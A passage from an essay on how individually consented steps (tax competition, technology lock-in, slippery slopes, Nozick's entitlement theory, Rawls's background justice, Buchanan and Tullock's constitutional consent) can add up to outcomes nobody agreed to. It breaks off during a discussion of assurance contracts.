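Although governments cut their rates, corporate tax rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* reports from the same statistics. In low-income countries it rose from 0.8% of national income to 3.1%. So governments did not end up with less than they began with, as the two countries in the example did. One likely reason is that profits grew. Governments might have collected even more without tax competition, but a comparison with the figures for 2000 can't show whether they would have.

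More than 140 countries and territories have since agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% in one country, a government can collect the difference as a top-up. A country that cuts its rate below the minimum may then save the group nothing and only let another government collect the money. RegFollower, a tax news service, reported the OECD's suggestion that governments may have stopped cutting rates partly because they expected this tax. That is possible, but rates levelled off around 2020 and the first countries did not apply the tax until 2024, so the expectation alone would have had to stop the cuts.

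By 2026 the tax was in operation, and companies went through their first global filing season. *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season Reveals the Scale* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a software firm's review of filings in 34 jurisdictions. Ireland, long known for its low corporate tax, expects the top-up to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, although some people there had feared that higher taxes would drive companies away.

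Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether governments will now compete through regulation and tax incentives instead of tax rates. They already offer generous incentives for research, and the OECD thinks some of these may come from competition for assets that companies can easily move, such as patents. A minimum rate doesn't stop governments from competing in ways it doesn't cover.

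### Price wars

A baker who cuts the price of bread takes customers from other bakers. They cut their prices too, and soon every baker in town earns less. Nobody asked them whether they wanted this, and their losses could equal those of the ten firms. Yet most people would call it healthy competition and would object if the bakers met to stop it.

The two cases differ in how they affect everyone else. Customers save whatever the bakers lose on each loaf, and some people who couldn't afford bread before now can. When the ten firms drop their inspections, they lose 70 between them and their customers get goods that are less safe. Schelling warns that when a group is stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, finding a way out is the group's own problem and "not necessarily ours". The group might be racketeers enforcing a code of silence, or businesses organising a monopoly.

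So one can't recognise a race to the bottom just by looking at the competitors. The exclusive contracts do harm even if the seller's gain counts in full, because the buyers lose 27 and the seller gains 21. Tax competition is harder to judge, because companies keep what treasuries lose. People who think governments waste money can see a tax cut as a benefit, like a cheaper loaf, while those who think the money would have paid for schools will see it as a lowered standard. Figures on rates and revenues don't settle this disagreement, which is about whether the money does more good when companies keep it or when governments spend it.

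Like the railroad at Ithaca, the bakers had no right to their customers' business, so they can't complain merely because they never agreed to lose it. Someone who objects to a race to the bottom needs a further reason, such as that the competitors damaged something others had a claim to, or that nearly everyone would be better off under a rule.

### Whether a choice under pressure is voluntary

A defender of the outcome can reply instead that, although other firms may have worsened the fourth firm's options, it still had two and picked the one it liked better. People often choose between options that others have made worse, and nobody normally says that their choices don't count.

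Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a choice is still voluntary when other people have narrowed the options by acting within their rights. In his example, twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry, and everyone agrees on how desirable each of the others is. The most desirable man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last two would each have preferred any of the other twenty-five possible partners, but they marry because they prefer each other to staying single. Nozick says that they marry voluntarily.

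Unlike Nozick, Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whoever is responsible for that. For Nozick, the fourth firm chose voluntarily as long as the others were free to drop their inspections, and in this example no law required inspections. For Olsaretti, the firm chose voluntarily if it could have carried on at −3, but not if −3 would have bankrupted it.

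On either account, many of the choices in these races are voluntary. A student can live without TikTok, though she may not enjoy it. Ada would have lost one cent by refusing the seller. An AI company that releases a system early because its rivals are about to do so is often choosing voluntarily too. It would also be unwise to say that pressure from competitors always invalidates consent, since nobody could then validly accept a job during a recession.

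A critic of the outcome can concede all this, because even wholly voluntary consent to a step is not consent to the sum.

If the defender claims that anyone who joins in accepts the result, then, oddly, people can object only if they first take a loss. The fourth firm could keep its right to complain only by giving up 2, and the other firms would drop their inspections anyway. A student who wanted TikTok gone would first have to quit while her classmates stayed on it, and the average user would want to be paid $55 a month to do that.

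## Lock-in through small decisions

A determined student could bear a loss of $55 a month. In other cases, each step makes it harder to turn back, until nobody can do it alone. The result is lock-in, a situation that has become too hard to leave, even though people could have refused each step towards it.

### What a fare leaves out

Kahn traced the loss of the Ithaca trains to the way travellers paid for them. A fare pays for one trip. A traveller may also value knowing that the train will run the next time snow closes the roads, but she can't pay for that at the ticket window.

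Suppose 4,000 households each take the train three times a year at $5 a trip, so the railroad collects $60,000 a year. The service costs $150,000 a year to run, so the railroad closes it. If each household would also have paid $30 a year just to have the train available, the service was worth at least $180,000 a year to the town, and closing it was a mistake. No single household could have kept the train running by spending its $30 on six more trips it didn't want.

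The railroad's managers, unlike its customers, had to decide about the whole service, and their main evidence was the sale of single trips. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn observes that a customer's choice is usually smaller than a businessman's, because the businessman adds up in advance what a great many customers will do.

A yearly pass might have helped. If the railroad had sold one for $45 and carried nobody else, it could have collected the full $180,000. But it would have had to turn away people without passes, even in a snowstorm, and American railroads had a legal duty to carry anyone who paid the fare.

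### How early choices settle later ones

Kahn's diagnosis explains how people can lose an option without deciding to, but not why people who still have two options may all end up choosing the same one. The economist W. Brian Arthur's answer was that some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence* points out, for example, that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects with use the same one. Other technologies improve because engineers learn from experience with them.

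Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, supposes that two such technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. (He published the best-known version of the model in 1989.) Half the users favour A and half favour B. They arrive in random order, and each adopts one technology and keeps it. A user who favours A gets *a* + *r*·*n*A from adopting A and *b* + *r*·*n*B from adopting B. Here *a* is larger than *b*, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, and *r* is the value that each of them adds. She chooses B when

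*r*(*n*B − *n*A) > *a* − *b*,

that is, when B's lead is worth more to her than her own preference for A. Users who favour B follow the same rule in reverse.

Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 7 for users who favour A, these two values are swapped for users who favour B, and *r* is 1 for both groups. A user who favours A then chooses B once B leads by more than 3.

| User | Favours | Value of A to this user | Value of B to this user | Chooses | B's lead afterwards |
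|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 11 | B | 2 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | B | 8 | 12 | B | 2 |
| 5 | B | 8 | 13 | B | 3 |
| 6 | B | 8 | 14 | B | 4 |
| 7 | A | 11 | 12 | B | 5 |

The seventh user would have chosen A if she had come first. From now on everyone chooses B, so its lead can only grow. In Arthur's model, one technology always ends up locked in this way. The lead shifts as users arrive, until one technology is far enough ahead that even people who favour the other choose it.

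The seventh user would have lost only 1 by choosing A. Her choice would have cut B's lead to 3, so the next user who favoured A would have had no reason to switch to B. Twenty users later, B's lead is 25 and a user who favours A would lose 22 by choosing it. Each user is still free to choose A, but bringing the lead back to 3 would take 22 users in a row doing so, and even if all of them favoured A, they would lose 253 in total.

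This isn't necessarily a bad outcome. The seventh user gets 12 from B, while the first got only 10, and later users get more still. If A had won, the people who favour B would have had to take their second choice, so neither result is better overall when equal numbers favour each. But if 60% of users favour A, B still wins in this example with probability 1/(1 + 1.5⁴), or about one time in six, and most people then get their second choice permanently.

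Lock-in can also leave nearly everyone worse off than they could have been. Suppose all users have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth 9 and gains 3. The first user picks A, which gives the second a stronger reason to pick A, and so on. The eleventh user gets 20 from A. If the first ten had chosen B, she would have got 39, and only the first user would have been worse off, by 1.

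### The keyboard and the critics

The best-known supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur notes that a typewriter's forty or so keys can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁷ ways, yet nearly everyone uses the same layout. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists had become stuck with QWERTY even though August Dvorak's layout, patented in 1936, was faster.

In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY and found it weak. Much of the case for Dvorak's layout rested on a wartime US Navy study that reported large gains from retraining typists. They judged the study badly designed and thought Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on his layout gained no advantage over QWERTY typists who received extra practice. If the two layouts are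 about equally good, people have lost little by settling on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when people are stuck with something inferior, somebody can usually make money by getting them out. In the last example, B's owner could pay the first user slightly more than 1 to choose it, and everyone after that would choose B without being paid. Even after ten people had adopted A, the owner could pay the next four users about 11, 8, 5 and 2, or 26 in all, and the fifth would choose B without payment. Arthur's model leaves this out because it assumes the technologies are open to all and nobody can set their price.

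This is a good reason to doubt a claim of lock-in when somebody owns the better product. It is a weaker reason when nobody does, or when nobody yet knows which product will turn out better. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a choice as a market failure if people only later discover that it was inferior. That seems a fair way to judge the market, but it doesn't show that users consented to a result they could not have foreseen.

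### How one step prepares the next

Arthur's users keep the same tastes throughout. The law professor Eugene Volokh studied political decisions in which one step changes the conditions under which people consider the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) calls it a slippery slope when a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose.

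The first step can lead to the second by making it cheaper. Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. Some voters want only basic cameras, with tapes that the police soon reuse. Others also want face recognition and permanent archives. Another 18% think any cameras are a waste of money but would want to get full use out of them once the town had paid for them. Suppose a proposal needs 55% to pass.

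| Proposed change | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From no cameras to cameras with face recognition and archives | 42% | fails |
| From no cameras to plain cameras | 56% | passes |
| From plain cameras to face recognition and archives | 60% | passes |
| From face recognition and archives back to no cameras | 40% | fails |

The 18% switch sides between the votes because the town has already bought the cameras, though nobody's principles have changed. The losers include the 14% who wanted only plain cameras. They end up with the result they like least, even though their votes got the first proposal through.

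If that 14% foresee this, they can vote against the plain cameras, and support for the cameras then falls to 42%. The town then goes without cameras that a majority wanted, for fear of what might follow. Volokh suggests that the town could instead buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, so that the second step stays expensive.

A step can also change what people think is right. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that police didn't need a search warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dialled. When Congress later debated tracking people's internet use, both sides mostly took the telephone rule for granted and argued about whether the new proposal resembled it. Volokh thinks it can be reasonable to trust existing law in this way. Someone who knows little about peyote, for example, can take its illegality as evidence that it is dangerous, since legislators have probably consulted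 experts. But if people accept each measure because they trust the one before it, their acceptance of five measures may rest on a single independent judgement, about the first and mildest one.

Some steps get through because few people pay attention to them. Voters have little time for policy and spend it on large changes. Journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series. Anyone who fights hard over a small change also risks looking like an extremist. Volokh gives the example of a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons and told ABC News that gun control "does have to go one step at a time".

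The makeup of the group that decides may change too. Volokh imagines a population in which half own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, and non-owners support one by 75% to 25%, so the ban fails with 47.5% in favour. The legislature then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers. Over the years the share of owners falls to 40%, and support for the ban rises to 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

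These examples show only that such slides are possible. Volokh points out that creating a police department can be the first step towards a police state, and in some places it has been, but people sensibly accept the risk. He also acknowledges that a series of small changes may sometimes provoke more opposition than one large one.

### Experiments on gradual change

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people accept a gradual change more readily than a sudden one. They showed 76 people photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the amount. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then judged $14 estimates for six rounds.

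To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They received 4% of each estimate they approved, but each approval had a one in ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned about 6 cents on average in both groups. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of the $14 estimates, compared with 24% in the other group.

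Relying on this result would be unwise. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers, that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the original findings of one of the paper's studies. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

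Studies of people's own dishonesty have produced conflicting results. In the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they got the chance straight away than when they had first committed minor ones. Welsh and colleagues, whose research is described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, concluded instead that small misdeeds lead to larger ones. In one of their experiments, 73 students solved maths problems for cash, and the reward for each correct answer rose gradually for some and abruptly for others.

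So it remains uncertain whether people will accept a change in small steps that they would have rejected all at once. Lock-in can happen either way. Arthur's users know exactly what each technology offers them when they choose, and the voters in the camera example can notice every step and still end up with an outcome that most of them would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

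A patient in a drug trial can drop out at any time. This right protects her because she can usually go back to her previous treatment. The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, withdrawing would do one user little good because another user's data would still reveal information about him.

A person can withdraw her consent, but that doesn't bring back an alternative that other people's choices have removed. In March 1961, a traveller in Ithaca could stop taking the bus, but she could not take the train instead. Asking her every year whether she still agreed to travel by bus would have changed nothing, because she had no better option and would have said yes each time.

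Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to favour one side, everyone else joins them. A driver who regrets this can give up driving, but she can't safely drive on the other side, even if that side would have been better for everybody. Arthur adds that rewarding individual drivers for changing sides would probably not work.

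Drivers can change sides of the road only if they all do so together. Sweden switched from the left to the right early one Sunday morning in September 1967, on the orders of its parliament. More than four in five voters had chosen to stay on the left in a 1955 referendum, but they had to switch with everyone else.

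## Whether an outcome needs any consent beyond the steps that led to it

Few people think every Swede had to agree before the country could switch to driving on the other side of the road. Perhaps the outcomes of free exchanges don't need anyone's agreement either. Someone who defends the closing of the Ithaca trains could then stop trying to prove that the travellers consented to it, and argue only that nobody wronged anybody in the steps that led to it.

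### Just steps from a just start

The best-known defence of this view is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick holds that a person is entitled to a thing if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or justly received it from someone entitled to it, for instance by purchase or as a gift. A distribution of property is just if everyone is entitled to what they have. So "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just". Nozick compares this to logic, in which valid reasoning from true premises leads only to true conclusions, however many steps it takes.

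Nozick points out that the comparison between just transfers and valid inferences fails in one respect. A conclusion is true if someone could have validly derived it from true premises, even if nobody did. But a thief has no right to a watch merely because the owner could have given it to him. Justice in property depends on what actually happened, so Nozick calls his principle historical. He contrasts it with principles based only on who ends up with what.

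His most famous argument concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain:

1. Everyone starts with the share of wealth that the reader's own favourite theory of justice would give them.
2. People who are entitled to their shares may spend them as they like.
3. Over a season, a million fans each choose to pay Chamberlain 25 cents to see him play.
4. Everyone else still has the whole of their own just share, so nobody else has a complaint.
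5. So the new distribution is just, although Chamberlain now has $250,000, more than anyone else.

To preserve the original distribution, a government would have to stop the fans from paying or keep taking the money back. Nozick concludes that maintaining almost any pattern of distribution requires continuous interference in people's lives.

Nozick's argument doesn't depend on the fans having agreed to the new distribution, so it avoids the mistake of treating consent to each step as consent to the combined outcome. It does assume that the starting distribution was just. Where people took land by conquest or grew rich from slavery, Nozick thinks justice requires rectification, though he admits he has no worked-out theory of how to do it. Anyone who uses his principle to defend an actual distribution therefore has to defend its history as well.

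### What the fans paid for

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2009) argues that the fans agreed to less than Nozick supposes. They wanted to see a game, but it doesn't follow that they wanted Chamberlain to become much richer than everybody else. Cohen's main reason for limiting what one person may own, however he came by it, is to prevent him from gaining "an unacceptable amount of power over others" (quoted on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, 2005). Chamberlain might just spend his money on cars, but he might also gain such power by buying the only newspaper in town.

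Fans who valued equality more than basketball might refuse if they were asked to consent to the game and its effects together. But if one fan stays at home, she misses the game and Chamberlain still gets $249,999.75. Like the ten firms that dropped their inspections, she never gets to choose between the old state of affairs and the new one.

People who don't like basketball have agreed to nothing. They still have their money, but what they can buy with it depends partly on how much others have. Someone with $10,000 has a fair chance of buying a house when the other bidders also have $10,000, but much less of a chance when one of them has $250,000. Nozick can't even tell children born after the season that they still have their whole share, because they had none in the original distribution. If Chamberlain leaves his fortune to his own children, that generation will grow up with unequal prospects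 because of payments made before they were born.

In a footnote about effects on bystanders, Nozick asks what difference it would make if the people who made the exchange had each used their property to the same effect. If a million fans may pool their quarters to buy the newspaper, it seems odd for a bystander to have a complaint when Chamberlain buys it with the same money. The obvious reply is that a million fans would rarely agree on what to print, whereas Chamberlain could keep a politician who offended him out of the paper on his own.

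Nozick argues more generally that people have no right to a say in a decision merely because it affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini thought about retiring, his musicians stood to lose their jobs, but the decision was still his. Someone who lends out her bus for a year can take it back afterward even if the borrowers have come to depend on it. On this view, a bystander who objects to Chamberlain's fortune has no right to veto it, because the money was never hers.

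The examples are convincing because hardly anyone doubts that a woman may choose her own husband. But Cohen and Nozick disagree about whether a person's right over her money includes a right to help create a very large concentration of power. If it doesn't, limiting Chamberlain's fortune takes away nothing that the fans were entitled to give. Nozick asks what the original shares were for if people couldn't do anything with them. That is a good objection to a rule that forbids gifts and ticket sales, but it has less force against a tax on very large fortunes, which would let the fans see the game and Chamberlain keep much of the money.

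Fans who care about equality could also promise to stay away if enough others do the same. Nozick suggests a similar contract for people who would give to the poor only if others gave too. But he would not let them force anyone to join, even if nearly everyone preferred a compulsory scheme. Cohen's reply still has supporters. *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, uses the reply to argue that preserving liberty doesn't require people to accept an unequal society.

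### People who sell shares in themselves

Nozick also tells a story in which apparently just steps lead to a result he dislikes. Some people who want more money begin to sell shares in themselves. A buyer gets a say in matters such as which jobs the seller may take, which drugs she may use or how much of her income goes to various causes. Before long, a few investors own most of the rights in some people and can order them about. Nozick says that this isn't unjust, because it came about through voluntary exchanges from a just start, but that some people find it intolerable.

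Later sellers therefore add a condition to their shares that bars anyone who already owns more than a certain number from buying another. Ownership spreads out, and people spend their days at shareholders' meetings, voting on matters such as each other's hairstyles. Everyone then gathers for three days of trading, after which each person owns exactly one share in every person, including herself. A single meeting can now make rules for everybody. Nozick calls this system demoktesis, ownership of the people by the people, and remarks that it looks like a modern democratic state.

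If three people make the trade, each starts with the whole of herself and ends with a third of each of the three. Her shares still add up to one whole person (3 × ⅓ = 1), so by that count nobody has lost anything. But each can now lose a vote about her own life by two to one, and in a society of a thousand she would control only a thousandth of herself.

The children haven't sold anything. When they grow up, the corporation offers each of them one of its shares in exchange for all the rights in herself. A few refuse. One faction on the board says the refusers have tacitly consented by staying, but almost nobody believes this. The board eventually lets them leave, but they would have to go to Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months. They can't buy land and set up on their own, because the members agreed at the great convention that no land could leave the corporation's control.

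Some critics use the story against Nozick, on the grounds that a theory that lets people sell their freedom piece by piece looks like a bad theory of freedom. *Redistribution and the Growth of the State*, published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, defends him by treating demoktesis as an allegory of how democratic states come to violate rights, and argues that slavery is incompatible with rights as Nozick understands them. But Ellerman (2015), in *Does classical liberalism imply democracy?*, quotes a passage in which Nozick says he believes a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Nozick reportedly had doubts about this later in life, though Ellerman notes that Nozick never developed a theory to replace it.

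The allegorical reading is probably what Nozick intended, since he says in his preface that he designed the tale to make such a state unattractive. But it doesn't remove the difficulty for his principle. If the sales were just, the original sellers can't complain that the result is unjust, however much they hate it. Nozick can accept this and still condemn actual democracies, because their citizens never sold anyone these rights. He says that a state's structure is unjust if it could have arisen justly only through everyone's consent and some actual person would not consent. So he sometimes requires consent to the whole, but for institutions that limit people's rights and not for distributions of property.

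This has an odd consequence for the children. Suppose two countries have the same laws and elections, but only one began with sales of shares. A young woman in either country has sold nothing and has nowhere else to live. If she signs in the first country, Nozick's account of voluntary choice seems to leave her without a complaint, because everyone who narrowed her options acted within their rights. In the second country, she can call the same treatment unjust.

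One way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that people can sell such rights. Ellerman argues that people may delegate power to representatives who act for them, but can't give up the right to govern themselves. The first sale in the story would then be void, and the rest would never follow. A libertarian who accepts this can keep the historical principle but has to count fewer kinds of steps as just.

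After demoktesis, Nozick describes another series of small steps. A slave with a brutal master gets a kinder one, then some days off, then permission to work for wages if he sends back three-sevenths of them. By the ninth case he has 10,000 masters, who are bound by the same decisions and count his vote with their own. Nozick asks which change made this no longer the tale of a slave. As with the paradox of the heap, a reader who can't say which change did so needn't conclude that the man is still a slave.

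### All the water in the desert

Nozick accepts one limit on what lawful purchases may add up to. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people may take unowned things as their property when they leave "enough and as good" for others. In Nozick's version of this Lockean proviso, nobody may make a thing her own if others end up worse off because they can no longer use it. The baseline is roughly how they would have fared if nobody had been able to take such things as property. Someone who would leave others below that baseline may still go ahead if she compensates them.

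The proviso forbids anyone from claiming all the drinkable water in the world. Nozick adds that it must also forbid claiming some of it and buying the rest. He imagines a buyer who makes simultaneous secret offers to all the owners of some substance. Each owner sells, assuming she can easily buy more from the others. Every owner had a just title and agreed to the sale, but the buyer now has a total that nobody could justly have claimed at the start.

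Nozick's solution is that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, so nobody ever had a right to pass on her water in a way that helped to build such a total. The proviso can also limit an owner who has bought nothing. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, although Nozick says the case would be different if the hole survived because of the owner's special precautions.

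He denies that this turns his theory into one that judges outcomes. A medical researcher who uses common chemicals to make the only cure for a disease may refuse to sell it, even if people die without it. Patients need the drug as badly as travellers in the desert need water. But she hasn't taken away anything they would otherwise have had, since the chemicals are still available to everyone.

That is a real difference, but the limit still changes what Nozick can claim about consent. An owner who answers the secret offer can't tell whether her sale is permissible by examining the sale alone, because it depends on what all the other owners are doing. Just steps still lead to just outcomes, but only because the test for whether a step is just now includes the total, which somebody has to track.

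Nozick doesn't expect this to happen often. As a buyer acquires more of a scarce thing, the rest becomes more expensive, and private property makes people so productive that few of them fall below the baseline. He believes a free market would not violate the proviso. The proviso doesn't help the travellers of Ithaca, because even without the train they were far better off than they would have been in a world without private property. But someone can accept the form of Nozick's limit and still ask why the baseline should be so low.

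### How fair agreements can undo the conditions that made them fair

In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, John Rawls (1978) argues that principles of justice apply first to the basic structure, the way a society's main institutions fit together. These institutions include the constitution, the family, the forms of property and the organisation of the economy. One role of the basic structure is to secure background justice, the social conditions under which particular agreements count as free and fair.

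Suppose ten mills in a valley compete for workers. A worker who dislikes one mill's offer can try nine others. Then one owner retires and sells to a neighbour at a price they are both happy with, and over the next thirty years eight more sales leave a single owner. A young woman now signs the same contract her mother signed, but unlike her mother, she can't go elsewhere. Each sale was fair when the owners made it, but together the sales removed the conditions that had made the mother's contract fair.

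Nozick's proviso doesn't help the daughter if she is still better off than she would have been without private property. A rule for mill owners that would have helped her would also be hard to write. It could forbid an owner to sell if her sale and any later ones would together leave workers with too little choice. The first seller couldn't apply this rule, because nine competing owners would remain and she couldn't know whether they would sell too. The last seller could, but he might fairly ask why he alone had to keep his mill.

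Rawls makes the same point about inheritance. Parents can't be expected to work out how all the bequests in the country will affect the next generation and adjust their wills accordingly. A tax on large inheritances can correct for those effects instead, so parents need to know only the tax rate and can leave their property to whomever they like within the law. Martin (2016), in *A non-ideal global basic structure*, calls this a division of labour, in which institutions maintain justice in the background so that individuals are free to run their own lives.

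Martin reads Rawls's argument as largely an answer to Nozick, though both start from much the same observation. Nozick had argued that people could not maintain a pattern of distribution voluntarily, even if they all wanted to, because each would have to know how her actions combined with those of distant strangers and then coordinate with them. He concluded that we should give up on patterns, whereas Rawls takes people's ignorance as a reason to leave the task to institutions. A tax that people know about in advance also seems less intrusive than an official who stops fans at the ticket window, although Nozick would object that the tax still takes what belongs to someone else.

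How often fair agreements erode background justice is an empirical matter. The erosion might be offset if a mill owner divides her business among five children, or if high profits tempt someone to open a competing mill. Rawls thinks that background justice tends to erode over time, but his case for institutions that can correct this requires only that the rules of fair exchange don't prevent the erosion, not that it happens everywhere.

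### Whether Rawls has replaced consent with something else

To correct a drift, officials need a standard to correct it towards. In a passage that Martin quotes, Rawls says that a conception of justice must include an ideal form for the basic structure, which society uses to limit and adjust the accumulated results of what people do. The mill owners never agreed to this ideal. If it can justify breaking up a business that somebody built through voluntary purchases, then whether the outcome is acceptable seems to depend on the ideal and not on anyone's consent.

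Nozick raises a version of this objection in the same footnote on Chamberlain. He allows that a theory with background institutions might accept much of what he says. But he adds that the constraints those institutions impose need a justification unless the institutions result from people's voluntary actions.

Rawls's defenders can answer that consent alone could never justify an outcome. Whether the daughter agreed freely depends, as it did for Basu's labourer, on what options she was entitled to. The philosopher Miriam Ronzoni, whom Martin quotes, argues that in a complex society no account of free and fair agreement can be sustained unless institutions maintain the background conditions. On this view, a law that keeps several employers in the valley protects the workers' ability to consent. Nozick's test of voluntary choice also depends on a prior standard, a system of rights that the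 workers never consented to. By that test, even a worker who must take a job or starve can be choosing voluntarily.

This is a good answer for part of what Rawls wants. But as Nozick quotes him, Rawls also holds that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, particularly the least advantaged. Suppose all ten mills are still competing, every worker can afford to turn down a bad offer, and a new tax would raise the poorest workers' incomes by $500 a year at the owners' expense. Rawls's principle might require the tax, even though everyone could make free agreements without it.

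Martin makes a related point against Ronzoni, that a society can be unjust even if its background justice has not eroded. Martin also finds a separate argument in Rawls, that the basic structure matters because it so deeply affects people's prospects and even their ambitions. A girl who grows up without ever imagining a life outside the mill may have been treated unjustly before she is old enough to sign anything. Her complaint may be sound, but it isn't about the terms on which people make agreements.

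So the objection is right about much of Rawls's standard. Rawls tries to connect the standard to agreement by asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. But he says in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that this procedure could never take place, unlike the libertarian history of just steps. The mill owner who loses part of her business therefore has to accept a correction based on an agreement that no one has made.

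Rawls's standard also permits some unwanted outcomes. When the trains stopped, the people of Ithaca kept their legal rights, their votes and most of their opportunities, so they could hardly say that background justice had broken down. They might still have voted to pay for the trains if anyone had asked them.

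## Asking people to consent to rules, to outcomes, and again later

If the people of Ithaca had been asked whether to keep the trains, the result would have depended on how many of them had to say yes. In the earlier example, 4,000 households each valued having a train available at $30 a year, and fares fell $90,000 a year short of the railroad's costs. A yearly levy of $22.50 per household would have closed the gap and left each household $7.50 better off. But if every household had to agree to the levy, any one of them could have refused unless the others paid for its agreement. The others stood to gain almost $30,000 a year together, so it could have demanded nearly that much, and so could every other household.

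### Agreeing on the rules first

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to get around such holdouts in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They suggested that people should consent to the rules for making decisions rather than to every decision.

In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock describe a person who weighs two costs. One is the harm she expects from other people's decisions. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and disappears under unanimity because she can veto anything that would hurt her. The other is the cost of reaching agreement. It rises slowly while the group can replace anyone who asks for too much, then steeply once everyone must agree and people can gain by holding out. She prefers the rule with the lowest total cost. The numbers below, for a town of 100 households, are invented, but the two costs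 behave as Buchanan and Tullock describe.

| Households that must agree | Expected harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 25 | 110 | 5 | 115 |
| 51 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 67 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| 90 | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

She would choose the rule that requires 67 households. If leaving the matter to private choice would cost her 90, she would also accept a bare majority, but she would prefer private choice to any of the other four rules. For decisions that could take away her property, she would want a rule closer to unanimity, because the expected harm stays high until nearly everyone has a veto.

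Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae gave a reason to favour it. Suppose three people are each as likely to favour a change as to oppose it, and they mind getting a change they dislike as much as missing one they want. Under unanimity, a person is disappointed when she wants the change and at least one of the others doesn't, which happens with probability ½ × ¾, or 3/8. Under majority rule, she is disappointed only when both of the others disagree with her, and the probability of that is ¼.

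Unanimity does worse here because it favours the default, which is whatever happens when people fail to agree. In Ithaca, if keeping the trains requires everyone's consent, one household can end the service, but if stopping them does, one passenger can make the railroad run them at a loss for as long as she likes. A unanimity rule can't show that people agreed to the default, because nobody has to consent to it.

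Buchanan and Tullock still want unanimity at one point, when people choose the rules. At that stage, like a card player discussing the rules before the deal, a person doesn't know whether she will usually be in the majority or the minority, so she has little reason to favour either. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that everyone might therefore agree to let later decisions pass without unanimity. An outvoted person still suffers a loss, which they compare to smoke from a neighbour's chimney, but she accepted that risk in return for decisions the group could reach.

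This is an attractive answer to the problem of small steps because the person choosing a rule has to estimate what a whole series of decisions will do to her. But her estimate may be wrong. The three voters who each lost $100 by passing three proposals could all have agreed beforehand to decide each one by majority vote.

In 1945, a family in Ithaca might not have known whether it would own a car in 1961. It might then have agreed, along with everyone else, that no railroad could close a town's last passenger service until residents had voted on whether to cover its losses. By 1958, a family with two cars would have known how it meant to vote and would have had a reason to reject the rule. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions in which one side already has the advantage. They also assume unanimity at the first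 stage, because any other rule for choosing rules would itself have to be chosen by some rule, but they don't say how people would reach it.

No such meeting took place in Ithaca. An 1887 act of Congress created the federal commission that let the railroad stop its trains, and hardly anyone who lost the service in 1961 had had a say in that act.

### Agreeing only if others do

A household may be willing to pay for the train but unwilling to pay alone. An assurance contract deals with this by having everyone who signs agree to pay a fixed amount only if enough others sign by a certain date. The website Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if their pledges reach the project's target.

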